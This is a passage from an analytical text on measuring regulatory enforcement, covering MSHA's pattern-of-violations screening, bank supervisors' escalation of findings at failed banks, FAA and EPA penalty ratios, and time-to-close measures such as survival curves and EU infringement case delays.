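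The effect may have worn off. Of the warned mines that the auditors could follow for three inspection periods, 85% met a target. Main's reply also describes mines that improved after a warning and then returned to the list. At Deep Mine No. 8 in West Virginia and Justice #1, owned by Massey Energy, MSHA responded less strongly to the relapse than to the original problem. Deep Mine No. 8 received warnings in November 2007 and May 2008 and met its target both times. When the model flagged it again in February 2009, MSHA sent no letter, partly because of the earlier improvements, and the mine's rate of serious violations rose. Justice #1 met its target after a warning in 2007. MSHA did not warn it again when it reappeared in 2009, and its rate rose too. In April 2010, inspectors took 42 enforcement actions there in one week.

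Operators could also gain time by submitting a written plan for reducing violations, which gave a mine up to 90 days until MSHA completed its inspection, instead of 60. Some of the plans that MSHA accepted were only one page long, and the agency did not check whether operators carried them out.

### Contested citations

The requirement for final citations affected the list more than any other part of the model the auditors tested. They ran a corrected version of the program on MSHA's data from May 10, 2010, and got a list of 16 mines. When they removed the requirement, the list grew to 91.

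An underground mine with 40 serious citations easily meets the first criterion. If its operator contests 25 of them, only 15 are final, and the mine fails the eighth criterion. A contest that lasts long enough keeps the citations out of the review period even if the operator eventually loses. The auditors did not measure how many operators contested citations for this reason. The increase from 16 to 91 is an upper limit on the number of mines that escaped through contests they should have lost, because the commission would have overturned or reduced some of the citations.

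The same change would alter the escalation rate even if MSHA acted no differently. Seventy-five mines would move from "did not qualify" to "qualified and nothing followed". Few qualifying cases are weak evidence of good compliance when firms can delay qualification.

### Upper Big Branch and the software errors

On April 5, 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Eight days later, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) announced that a programming error had kept the mine off its September 2009 list of mines with a potential pattern of violations.

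The inspector general then found three more errors in the program. It could count citations that MSHA or the commission had vacated, it could include the record of a mine's previous owner, and for some mines other than coal mines it added up the wrong spreadsheet columns. On the May 2010 data, the corrected program listed 21 mines instead of 17, dropping one and adding five, all of them coal mines. MSHA hadn't kept copies of its old data, so nobody could rerun the five real screenings to see which other mines it had missed.

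MSHA had also misstated its own criteria. It published a threshold of "at least" 20 serious citations, but the program required more than 20. An operator or miner using the published criteria could get a mine's status wrong.

The error at Upper Big Branch shows that an auditor needs to test how the regulator produced its list of qualifying cases before relying on the number in it. The error's effect is less clear. A warning might have lowered the mine's violation rate, as it did at most of the other mines that received one, but the audit can't show that this would have prevented the accident. Even without the error, MSHA might not have sent the warning because of the limit of two mines per field office.

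Main called the system "badly broken" and promised to rewrite it. The sanction first took effect in April 2011, when MSHA put two coal mines, one in Kentucky and one in West Virginia, on pattern status. In January 2013 a new MSHA rule dropped both 1990 restrictions, so the agency no longer had to wait for citations to become final or send a warning first.

### Two banks with open findings

MSHA at least had a list of mines that met written criteria. US bank regulators often have no such list, as became clear after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reviewed what examiners had told the two banks since 2018 and how the regulators had followed up.

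Examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, record a problem at a bank as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more serious, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't respond adequately, the Federal Reserve can take an informal enforcement action, such as an agreement in which the bank commits to corrections. Formal actions include cease-and-desist orders and fines. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank and issued it the following findings.

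| New findings | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring attention | 10 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Requiring immediate attention | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

None of the new findings in 2018 and 2019 were in the more serious category, but 40% were in 2022, so examiners did become more insistent. Of the 68 findings, 15 concerned liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out deposits on demand) or risk management, the weaknesses that contributed to its failure. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 findings still open when the bank failed. Officials told GAO that the bank had about three times as many as the average bank in the same supervisory program.

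The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and lowered the bank's ratings in August. It had not completed the action when California's regulator closed the bank on March 10, 2023.

Signature Bank's main federal regulator was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 2018 FDIC examiners told the bank to improve its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan, and those findings stayed open until the bank failed. The FDIC lowered the bank's liquidity rating in 2019. It issued an enforcement action the day before New York's regulator closed the bank.

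Examiners identified important weaknesses at both banks years before they failed, so poor detection does not explain the failures. GAO concluded that earlier escalation could have helped prevent them. That is plausible, but two failed banks can't show how often regulators escalate, or how many banks with similar findings fixed the problems and survived.

### Criteria that an auditor can apply

An auditor cannot calculate the Federal Reserve's escalation rate for these findings, because no rule determined when a bank qualified for enforcement. The Fed's manual listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number of open findings and their importance to the bank's soundness, but it set no threshold for the number and did not define which issues were material. Silicon Valley Bank had 17 open findings at the end of 2019. Whether it qualified for enforcement then, in 2021 or only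 in July 2022 is a matter of opinion.

A separate law does require regulators to act as a bank's capital (its cushion against losses) falls below fixed levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature also exceeded its requirements. The law therefore required no action against either bank, although both were months from failure. Its thresholds were clear but of little use because they were based on capital, which deteriorates last.

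GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt clearer escalation procedures with measurable criteria, and that Congress consider requiring early action on problems other than low capital. Federal Reserve officials argued that specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerge, and a list written after one crisis may indeed miss the causes of the next. But measurable criteria can serve as a minimum that leaves examiners discretion to act earlier, as the Bank for International Settlements (an organization of central banks) suggested in a report that GAO cited.

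The FDIC moved partway toward such a minimum in August 2023. Its examiners must now consider an enforcement action if a serious finding is repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and must explain in writing if they decide against it. At Signature, this rule would have required examiners to consider an action as early as 2019. They might still have decided against it, but the written explanations would give auditors a list of qualifying cases and the reasons examiners took no action.

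GAO found better results at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For a second report in November, also titled *Bank Supervision* (2024), it reviewed 101 OCC findings at 19 banks and found no case where the OCC failed to escalate a finding that appeared to meet its criteria for escalation. Under OCC policy, a formal action is likely once a bank's overall rating falls to 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The OCC also aims to present a proposed action within 180 days of starting the examination that uncovered the problem. The Federal Reserve had no such deadline for complex cases and took about ten months after downgrading another large institution to issue an informal action against it.

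In one OCC case, examiners criticized a community bank's risk controls and returned about three months later to examine its financial technology business. They found two violations of law and took informal action. When the next annual examination showed that the bank had not kept to its plan and was still expanding the business, the OCC took formal action.

The sample doesn't represent all national banks, and the OCC's complete data are less reassuring. About 9% of the findings it issued in 2018 were still open in May 2023, and only about half of those were connected to an enforcement action. OCC policy favors stronger action when problems persist for more than three years, especially if the bank has made too little progress. Some of the banks whose open findings weren't connected to an enforcement action may have been making progress, but the totals don't show this.

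GAO found problems at the FDIC that could distort any escalation rate. Examiners on two of the four bank teams GAO interviewed said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. A deleted finding can never qualify for escalation, so deletions could make the rate look better. The FDIC also had no central record of its less serious findings, and its staff had to compile spreadsheets by hand to answer GAO's request.

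The FDIC has since built systems to track those findings, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented in 2025. The four others from the November report were still open then, including one calling for FDIC managers to formally consult examiners before changing their findings. The Federal Reserve has not adopted measurable criteria either. Its staff told GAO on August 7, 2026, more than three years after the failures, that they were still evaluating the procedures. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on GAO's recommendation to it.

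### Fewer formal findings since November 2026

While these recommendations remained open, two of the three regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, changed what examiners may formally cite. Their joint rule, issued on August 27, 2026 and effective November 2, sets uniform standards for matters requiring attention. It also defines for the first time an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

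The regulators' stated reason for the rule is to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). Examiners can still tell a bank about lesser problems as "supervisory observations". Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reports that the change raises the threshold for formal criticism and gives banks more of the responsibility for managing risk. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

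The two failed banks provide arguments for both sides. A bank with 31 open findings may not know which ones matter most, and a regulator that issues fewer may find it easier to insist on each. But before 2022, when both banks looked financially strong, much of the examiners' criticism concerned stress tests, contingency plans and risk management. Whether such findings would meet the new standard depends on how examiners interpret "material". *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to the phrase "material financial risk" as legally ambiguous in a related proposal to change bank ratings.

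The rule will also make escalation rates from before and after November 2026 hard to compare. Suppose banks leave 200 findings uncorrected for a year and the regulator escalates 50 of them, a rate of 25%. If 120 become observations under the new standard and the regulator escalates 40 of the remaining 80, the rate doubles to 50% even though the regulator took fewer enforcement actions. An auditor would also need a record of the observations, including whether the banks acted on them, to separate the effect of reclassification from a change in enforcement.

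## Penalties relative to violations

Few violations qualify for a regulator's strongest sanctions. For the rest, a firm can expect a warning or a fine, and the penalty ratio measures the average size of that consequence. The number of penalties divided by the number of violations found gives the chance that a detected violation brings a penalty, while the total amount of the penalties divided by the same number gives the average amount charged per detected violation.

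That price has four parts:

penalty per violation found = share of violations penalized × average penalty proposed × share of that amount left after review × share of the final amount collected

A ratio of $500 could have any of several causes, each needing a different fix: inspectors may issue warnings for almost everything, the law may set fines too low, lawyers may bargain them away, or firms may not pay.

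### What the FAA charged per case

GAO's 2004 audit of the FAA has enough detail to work through most of this formula. In fiscal years 1993 through 2003, the FAA closed nearly 200,000 enforcement actions. It ended 53% of them with an administrative action such as a warning notice, 28% with a legal sanction and 18% with no action. In about 25,900 cases, managers recommended fines totaling $334 million, and the FAA's lawyers later set final fines totaling $162 million.

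| Part of the ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of closed actions that ended in a fine | 25,900 ÷ 200,000 | 13% |
| Average fine proposed | $334 million ÷ 25,900 | $12,900 |
| Share left after review | $162 million ÷ $334 million | 48% |
| Share collected | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Fine per closed action | $162 million ÷ 200,000 | $810 |

The last part is missing because GAO used the same $162 million for both the fines the FAA imposed and those it collected. If some violators didn't pay, the true figure is below $810.

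But the $810 figure also leaves out more than half of the FAA's legal sanctions, mostly certificate suspensions and revocations. The FAA tended to fine companies and to suspend pilots and mechanics. A suspended mechanic can't certify a repaired aircraft as fit to fly, and the average suspension for mechanics was 63 days, which probably cost most of them more than $810. The dollar ratio is therefore a better guide to the penalties airlines expected than to those individuals expected.

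When penalties are measured by count, the result depends on which cases are in the denominator. Legal sanctions made up 28% of all actions the FAA closed, but just over a third if the auditor leaves out those that ended with no action. The FAA usually closed a case without action because no violation had occurred or because the inspector's report contained too little evidence. Leaving out the cases with no violation makes sense. But some cases had become "stale" because the FAA had not acted on them in time, and an auditor should keep these in, because a firm that escapes a sanction this way learns that delay can help it.

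The large share of warnings may also have reasons other than weak enforcement. FAA officials said they often used administrative actions for first violations that posed no continuing safety problem. The FAA also promised lenient treatment to airlines and pilots who reported their own violations, because otherwise few would have come forward. However, self-reported cases made up only about 13% of all administrative actions in the database (13,603 cases).

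### Why half of the money disappeared

FAA lawyers lowered managers' recommended fine in 79% of the 25,900 cases, left it unchanged in 16%, and raised it in 5%. Scheduled airlines did better than average. Their mean fine fell by 59%, from about $41,800 to $17,200, while their median fell by only 36%, from $11,000 to $7,000, which suggests that the largest fines were cut most. For foreign airlines, the mean fell by 77%.

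The FAA gave GAO several reasons for the reductions, and they have different effects on deterrence.

- **New evidence.** If a mechanical fault turns out to have caused what looked like a pilot's error, the original proposal was wrong. Dropping it doesn't make the next violation cheaper.
- **Correction.** The FAA lowered fines for violators who were fixing the problem, for example by retraining staff. This rewards compliance, but a firm may conclude that it can wait until an inspector arrives.
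- **Economic hardship.** A smaller fine may hurt a struggling company as much as a full one hurts a rich company. It also gives the struggling company less reason to spend money on safety that it would rather save.
- **Speed.** The FAA sometimes accepted less money to close a case without litigation and free its lawyers for other work. These discounts have nothing to do with the violation, and any firm with a good lawyer can expect one.

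The reductions are a poor measure of credibility if most of the $172 million difference came from new evidence, but firms had good reason to discount every proposed fine if most of it came from the lawyers' workload. The national database was missing the reasons for reductions, so it could not be used to tell which explanation was right, even for a repair station whose fine the lawyers had cut from $420,000 to $18,000. GAO found explanations in the few paper files it looked at, so the FAA had the information but could not easily compile it. In October 2007, according to GAO, the FAA began to require its lawyers to record every change and the reason for it in the case file.

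The 48% probably overstates how much of a proposed fine remains in the end, because it excludes cases in which the lawyers dropped the fine altogether. Later data suggest this omission matters. For fiscal years 2012 through 2019, GAO listed 8,238 fines recommended by the FAA's regional offices and 6,145 final fines, so at least a quarter of the recommendations did not lead to a fine.

Extending the series past 2018 raises another problem, because in September of that year the FAA told inspectors in most of its offices to stop proposing penalty amounts and leave them to its lawyers. The lawyers used to reduce the inspectors' proposals, and now they make the first proposal themselves. A penalty reduction measured from the first proposal will therefore shrink after the change, even if violators pay exactly what they would have paid before.

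### Inflation and single large cases

Inflation reduces the value of a fine that stays the same in dollars. From December 1996 until the end of 2003, the FAA could fine an airline at most $11,000 for a general safety violation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, such a limit loses about 16% of its value in seven years. An auditor who compares dollar amounts over a long period therefore has to adjust them for inflation, as the EPA Office of Inspector General did by stating all amounts in 2018 dollars.

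US law now requires most federal agencies to adjust their civil penalties for inflation every year. GAO's *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) found that 47 of 49 agencies had met all the requirements for 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, did not publish new amounts for its 340 penalties until January 28, 2026. One late adjustment makes little difference, but penalties lose a noticeable part of their value when a regulator skips several.

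The annual adjustment changes the penalty amounts written in law, which are often maximums, but not the amounts regulators charge. CMS fined most nursing homes far below its daily maximum, so raising that limit would not have directly changed their fines. The FAA's median final fine was $5,000 in both 2012 and 2019. At 2% annual inflation, the 2019 fine was worth about 13% less. The gap between maximum and actual fines also limited what Congress could achieve when it raised the FAA's maximum to $25,000 for certain companies in December 2003. GAO could not predict how the increase would affect deterrence because the FAA so often settled for less than it could have charged.

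A single large case can distort the total much more than inflation does. In 1998 the FAA fined one repair station $5 million. GAO left this case out of its comparison because the 742 other repair-station cases it identified brought in about $2.5 million in total over 11 years. Including it would have tripled the average repair-station fine.

Large proposals distort the penalty reduction in the same way. In fiscal year 2014, the median fine recommended by the FAA's regional offices was $11,000, but the mean was about $1.5 million. Either a few enormous proposals or errors in the database must explain the difference. Between 2012 and 2019, recommended fines totaled $2.7 billion and final fines totaled $209 million, or 8% of the amount recommended. But the share is 41% without 2014 and 2016, when the recommended total was also unusually large.

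EPA penalties in fiscal year 2019 were several times their 2018 level, but one case, against the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, accounted for 73% of the 2019 total. That year, 11 of the agency's 15 enforcement measures fell, and the penalty total dropped again in 2020. The 2019 total alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking the EPA had become much stricter.

Counting penalties avoids this problem because the Fiat Chrysler case then counts as only one penalty. The median also helps, but it has its own weakness, which the EPA's record for earlier years shows.

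### The EPA's penalties without a denominator

The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the EPA completed 53% fewer enforcement actions with penalties in fiscal year 2018 than in fiscal year 2007, and 58% fewer with injunctive relief, which is work the violator must do to comply or repair the damage.

The auditors had planned to start with 2006, but that year was an unusual peak and would have exaggerated the decline. The EPA concluded more cases in 2006 than in any other year of its history, and 42% of them concerned air pollution from large livestock farms, which were then a national priority. In each of the other 12 years, such cases made up less than 1% of the total.

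The median penalty rose from $2,556 to $8,949 in 2018 dollars even as penalties became rarer. The EPA had stopped pursuing many small cases, so the increase doesn't show that it charged more for the same violation.

| Actions with a penalty | 2007 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or less | 780 | 198 | −75% |
| More than $1,000 | 1,520 | 891 | −41% |
| Total | 2,300 | 1,089 | −53% |

Dropping the smallest penalties from a list raises the median of the rest. So although the typical penalty on record was more than three times as large in 2018 as in 2007, a small violator may have been less likely to be penalized in 2018.

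The change was partly deliberate. EPA managers told the auditors that they had concentrated on the most harmful violations, and a single complex case can take as much work as many simple ones. But the agency's enforcement budget also fell by 18% after inflation between 2006 and 2018, and its enforcement staff fell by 21%, while oil and gas production, farming and manufacturing all grew. Of the enforcement staff who answered the auditors' survey, 71% disagreed that the EPA had enough people to inspect facilities in 2017 and 2018.

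The auditors called the loss of resources a primary cause of the decline. It almost certainly contributed, but penalties fell much faster than staff, even in the larger cases. The choice of bigger cases and a 2017 policy of leaving more enforcement to the states probably each explain some of the gap. The reason matters little to a firm deciding whether to comply, because a violation goes unpenalized whether the regulator is short of lawyers or chooses to overlook it.

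The audit could not show whether the penalty ratio fell, because the EPA's annual reports gave the number of penalties but not the number of violations. Suppose inspectors found 10,000 violations in 2007. The 2,300 penalties that year would give a ratio by count of 23%. If inspectors found only 4,700 violations in 2018, that year's 1,089 penalties would also give 23%, and a firm caught breaking the rules would have been as likely to be penalized as in 2007. If they found 10,000 again, the ratio would have fallen to 11%.

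An auditor would also need the noncompliance rates (the share of regulated facilities that break the rules) that the EPA didn't measure. Without them, a fall in violations found could mean that firms were behaving better or that fewer inspectors were looking. The inspector general had been urging the agency to develop such measures since 2005, but this is hard because for many programs the EPA doesn't even know how many facilities it regulates. It did know that 20.3% of facilities with wastewater discharge permits were in significant noncompliance, and it aimed to halve that rate by the end of fiscal year 2022. For that program, at least, an auditor could compare penalties with violations.

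The auditors also thought the EPA's database was missing some informal actions. It contained 9,434 warning letters and similar notices from 2007 through 2018. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's enforcement office from December 2017 to January 2021, argued that the published figures were incomplete because the agency could bring a facility back into compliance without a formal case. The auditors replied that the EPA had no data to show whether this approach worked. They also cited the agency's own 1984 policy that a penalty should at least take away whatever the violator gained by breaking the law, which advice and training can't do.

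### When a regulator chooses to penalize less

An FAA policy announced in June 2015, now called the Compliance Program, offers a better-developed version of Bodine's argument. An inspector who finds a violation can respond with counseling, training or a change in procedures, as long as the violator is willing and able to comply. The FAA reserves legal action mainly for intentional or reckless conduct, failure to complete a correction, and unacceptable safety risks.

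The case for the policy is that accidents are rare in US aviation, so the FAA has to learn about hazards from minor incidents and mistakes. Airlines and pilots often know about these before an inspector does, and they have less reason to hide a mistake if admitting it doesn't lead to a fine. In terms of the expected-penalty formula, the FAA accepts a lower chance of sanction (s) in the hope of raising the detection rate (d). The FAA also argues that a fine does little about a violation caused by a simple error or a badly written procedure, because nobody weighed the costs and benefits of committing it.

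FAA officials described one airline that had reported many incorrectly installed parts. An FAA team traced part of the problem to an overcomplicated parts catalog and worked with the airline to fix it. The airline has since reported fewer such mistakes and shared the solution with other companies. If the FAA had fined the airline, the airline might have stopped reporting the mistakes before anyone looked at the catalog.

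The policy greatly reduced the number of recorded enforcement actions. According to GAO, seven FAA offices closed 9,079 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2012 and 2,661 in 2019, a fall of 71%. The largest office, which oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, went from 4,998 to 881. Most of the decline was in warning letters and other administrative actions, which compliance actions largely replaced, so the 71% fall does not show that the FAA had nearly given up on deterrence.

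The penalty ratio suggests the opposite. Fines rose from about 11% of FAA enforcement actions in 2012 to about 15% in 2019, even though their number fell from 964 to 400. But the FAA records compliance actions in separate databases, so the 2019 denominator omits most of the violations that inspectors handled with counseling. If FAA offices had closed 5,000 compliance actions that year, for example, including them would lower the ratio to about 5%. An auditor has to count every violation found, however the regulator handled it, before comparing the years before and after such a change.

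Even a correct ratio would show only that the FAA penalized a smaller share of violations, as the policy intended. In 2020, GAO found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy improved compliance by airlines and pilots. Three of the eight offices responsible for safety standards had begun their own evaluations, two planned to, and three had no plans to. Officials at one of those last three said that nobody had told them to do an evaluation.

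The evidence the FAA offered was weak. Officials pointed to a continuing fall in fatal accidents but acknowledged that the program was not the only cause. Officials in five of seven field offices thought compliance had improved. So did 8 of the 13 industry associations and organizations that the auditors asked, but the industry has a reason to favor the new policy because it pays fewer fines. There were also counterexamples, including an airline's maintenance contractor that failed to complete required inspections for 20 months although inspectors had issued compliance actions. The FAA never moved to enforcement in that case, as its own guidance called for.

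A much better test would be to compare how often violators reoffend after counseling and after a fine. The largest office tried to calculate how often violators reoffended, but many of its records didn't show why an inspector had taken a compliance action. Even with good records, the comparison would need care, because the FAA chooses counseling for the violators it considers most cooperative.

In May 2025, the FAA showed GAO that it had assessed the program every year for four years, using measures such as whether violators correct the problems that inspectors find. It also made these annual assessments mandatory. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented. But the FAA reports the results internally, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether compliance improved.

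### The EPA's record number of cases in 2025

The EPA's latest figures raise the same problems, although this time the case count rose. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) lists 2,127 civil cases concluded in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years, and more than $652 million in civil penalties, an average of about $307,000 per case.

Few violators paid close to the average penalty. According to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research group critical of the Trump administration, 71% of the cases that the EPA both began and settled in the first year of President Trump's second term carried no penalty. Cases that start and finish within a year tend to be simple, so the share for all cases is probably lower. A fair comparison with earlier years would use cases that also began and settled within a year.

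The penalty money appears to come from a small number of cases. The EPA can settle a case itself through an administrative order or, for more serious violations, go to court through the Department of Justice. The Environmental Integrity Project, another critic, counted $41 million in administrative penalties through September 2025, according to KPBS (2026). An EPA spokeswoman called the group's report "erroneous". If the figure is roughly right, most of the $652 million came from court cases. Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* reports that the EPA concluded fewer court cases than in any year for at least a decade. The record case count and the large penalty total therefore come from mostly different groups of violators.

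The EPA carried out 8,300 inspections, which it described as the second-highest number in eight years, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* found fewer inspections than in 2024 for air, water and toxic substances. Both claims can be true if 2024 had the most inspections of the eight years.

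The 2025 penalties also may not reflect enforcement decisions made in 2025. The fiscal year began in October 2024, almost four months before the change of administration. Inside Climate News noted that the government announced a penalty against the truck maker Hino Motors five days before the inauguration. Penalties lag behind inspections, often by several years in large cases.

This delay can distort the penalty ratio at any regulator. Suppose that inspectors find 1,000 violations a year and the regulator fines half of them two years later. If inspectors then make fewer inspections and find only 400 violations in a year, the regulator will still issue 500 fines that year for the older ones. The ratio rises from 50% to 125% just as enforcement weakens. To avoid this, an auditor can follow all the violations found in one year until each case ends, then divide the number of penalties by the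 number of violations. This ratio is more accurate, but the auditor can't calculate it until the last case ends.

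## Time taken to close findings

Delay in closing findings matters to firms as well as auditors, because a late penalty costs a firm less and a finding that stays open may cost it nothing. Time to close is the usual measure of delay, but auditors and regulators use the phrase for several different intervals.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Who may be causing a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to correction | The regulator records the finding | The regulator verifies the correction | The firm, or an inspector who hasn't returned |
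| Finding to sanction | The regulator records the finding | The penalty becomes final | The regulator, or a firm that contests the case |
| Sanction to payment | The penalty becomes final | The firm pays | The firm, or a regulator that doesn't pursue the debt |
| Age of the open backlog | The regulator records the finding | Still running on the date of the audit | Any of these |

The time taken to close a finding can vary greatly with the starting point. Safety+Health's *OIG report* gives averages for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates most US workplaces. The agency took 81 days after an inspection to issue a citation, and employers took 86 days after the inspection to correct the hazard. Measured from the citation, the average correction therefore took only about five days. Employers don't have to fix anything before the citation arrives, but in about a third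 of cases they did so within 24 hours of the inspection. If all these figures cover the same citations, the other two-thirds took nearly 130 days on average.

An average time to payment covers only the fines that companies have paid, so it can look acceptable while the worst debtors pay nothing. According to MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019), NPR reporters found mining companies that kept operating several mines despite persistently failing to pay their safety fines. The operators of one Kentucky mine ran up nearly $3 million in fines after an accident that killed five people. Federal auditors recommended that MSHA, the mine safety regulator, stop companies with unpaid fines from opening new mines, but MSHA replied that it had no legal authority to do so.

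### Why the average age of closed cases misleads

Suppose a regulator records ten findings on the same day. Firms correct six of them after two months, and the other four are still open two years later. The average time to close is two months, but this leaves out the four open findings because nobody knows how long they will take. Statisticians call such observations censored.

Counting the four open findings at their current age doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting average of 10.8 months is only a minimum and rises every month. If the regulator closes all four in month 25, the findings it closes that year will have an average age of 25 months, compared with two months in the first year. Its annual statistics will then show a sharp slowdown in the year it cleared its backlog.

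A survival curve, which plots the share of findings still open at each age, avoids both errors. For these ten findings, it stays at 100% for two months, drops to 40%, and remains there until month 24. A single average couldn't show that most of the firms acted quickly and the rest didn't act at all.

The calculation also works for findings of different ages. At each age when at least one finding closes, the auditor counts the findings that were open and under observation just before (n) and the findings that closed (d). The share still open at age t is then

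S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one term for each such age up to t. Suppose the regulator recorded ten more findings a month before the audit, and firms have closed none of them. Of the 20 findings, 14 (70%) are now open, but half of the 20 have hardly had time to close. In the survival curve, the new findings count only for their first month. At two months n is 10 and d is 6, so the curve falls to 40%, as before.

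The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that new findings will close about as fast as older ones did at the same age. An auditor who suspects that the regulator has slowed down can draw a separate curve for each year's findings. The curve falls whenever a case closes, even if the regulator dropped it without a correction, so the auditor has to count dropped cases separately.

### The European Commission's infringement cases

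The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), one of the more detailed audits of the time taken to close findings, concerns governments instead of firms. It examines how long the European Commission, the EU's executive, took to enforce EU law against member states from 2012 to 2023. The Commission checks whether member states apply EU law and can take them to the EU's Court of Justice.

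The Commission can begin with an informal dialogue, known as EU Pilot. If it opens a formal infringement case, it sends the government a letter of formal notice and may later refer the case to the Court. If the government doesn't comply with the judgment, the Commission can refer the case a second time and ask for financial sanctions. It can ask for sanctions at the first referral if the government has failed to notify it of the national laws that put an EU directive into effect. The Commission has set itself a benchmark for each stage.

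| Stage | Benchmark | Average, 2012 | Average, 2023 | Share over benchmark, 2012 | Share over benchmark, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to formal notice or closure | 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 34% | 48% |
| Informal dialogue | 9 months (since August 2020) | 9 months | 28.4 months | No benchmark yet | 65% of dialogues begun since August 2020 |
| Formal notice to first referral or closure, national laws not notified | 1 year | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 35% | 72% |
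| Formal notice to first referral or closure, other breaches | 3 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 13% | 48% |
| First judgment to second referral or closure | 18 months | 10.7 months | 42.8 months | 17% | 71% |

Every stage took longer in 2023 than in 2012, but the averages exaggerate the change because they cover only the cases that finished the stage in the given year. In 2023 the Commission's central office urged departments to decide on or close long-stalled cases. This clean-up raised the average for complaints by half a year, the entire increase since 2022, and contributed to the jump in the last row.

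The 2012 averages are probably too low for a different reason. The auditors included only cases begun in 2008 or later, so a case that received its formal notice in 2008 and then went through the Court had little time left to continue before 2012. The fourfold increase in the last row is the least reliable of the five in the table.

The average length of the informal dialogues rose from 9 months in 2012 to 17.5 in 2017 and 34.9 in 2020, before falling to 28.4 in 2023. In 2017 the Commission stopped routinely opening a dialogue before each formal case. With fewer new dialogues, a larger share of those it closed were old, which would raise the average even if the Commission worked no more slowly.

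Following dialogues from their start gives better evidence. The Commission began 896 dialogues after it introduced the nine-month benchmark, and 585 of them (65%) exceeded it, by an average of 10.9 months. If the 896 include dialogues that were less than nine months old at the end of 2023, the true share is higher. The dialogues had become slow, even if the rise from 9 months to nearly two and a half years overstates the change.

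Most of the delay came from the Commission. In dialogues that closed in 2023, governments took an average of 9.3 weeks to reply, within their limit of ten weeks. The Commission, which has the same limit, took 64.1 weeks to assess each reply, up from 14.9 in 2012. The auditors found no correlation between a department's number of dialogues and its speed. The transport department handled 913 dialogues and took an average of 10.7 months on each, while the department for communications networks handled 147 and averaged 23 months. The Commission's explanations include translation, internal approval, and problems that governments could fix only through large investments or reforms.

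Timing each stage separately can also leave out the time between stages. In December 2012 the Commission received a complaint about France's treatment of EU citizens and their families who wanted to live there. It closed an informal dialogue in January 2015 without a solution and launched a formal infringement case in July 2019. The four and a half years between the two stages are not counted in either one. France changed its rules in 2021, and the Commission closed the complaint ten years after registering it.

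The auditors found that the Commission had become faster at checking new national laws. Checking whether a law conformed to the directive took an average of 43.3 months for laws that governments notified in 2012–2016 and 25.8 months for those notified in 2017–2020, against a benchmark of 24 months. Some of this gain may be due to censoring, because the average includes only completed checks. The departments supplied their data in January 2024, so a check on a law notified in December 2020 could be included only if it had taken about three years or less, while a check on a 2012 law could have taken more than a decade. Of the 291 cases in the auditors' sample, 40 checks were still unfinished, and the Commission had no completion date for another 77.

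### Governments that pay and don't comply

Governments resolved 96.6% of infringement cases before the Commission proposed any sanction, and about three-quarters of the closed dialogues ended with the government complying. The Commission says governments comply faster as a referral with sanctions approaches. Long delays therefore don't show that governments ignore the Commission.

The cases that reached sanctions are more worrying. From the 1992 Maastricht Treaty to the end of 2023, the Court imposed financial sanctions in 47 cases. Governments complied in 31 of them, on average 1.3 years after the sanction. They were still in breach in the other 16, and in 13 of those they had been paying for more than three years. Excluding the three newer open cases, at least 13 of 44 (30%) remained unresolved after three years. The 1.3-year average doesn't reflect these delays because it covers only cases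 where governments eventually complied.

Governments had paid €1.41 billion in the 16 open cases, against €259 million in the 31 closed ones. Italy had paid €261.8 million over illegal landfill sites, in a case still open after nine years. The Commission points out that such judgments cover many breaches at once and that some require new infrastructure. That explains part of the delay, but a government that pays for nine years can also bear the payments. The auditors recommended that the Commission review whether the sanctions it proposes are large enough to deter.

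In its published reply, *Enforcing EU law*, the European Commission accepts nine of the ten recommendations. It rejects the one calling for annual public reporting against the benchmarks, arguing that they were designed for internal use and that numerical targets could put speed ahead of thoroughness. The second argument has some merit, since a department judged on its average closing time can improve it by closing easy cases and leaving the hard ones. The first is weaker because the recommendation covered only benchmarks the Commission had already published, such as the one-year limit for complaints.

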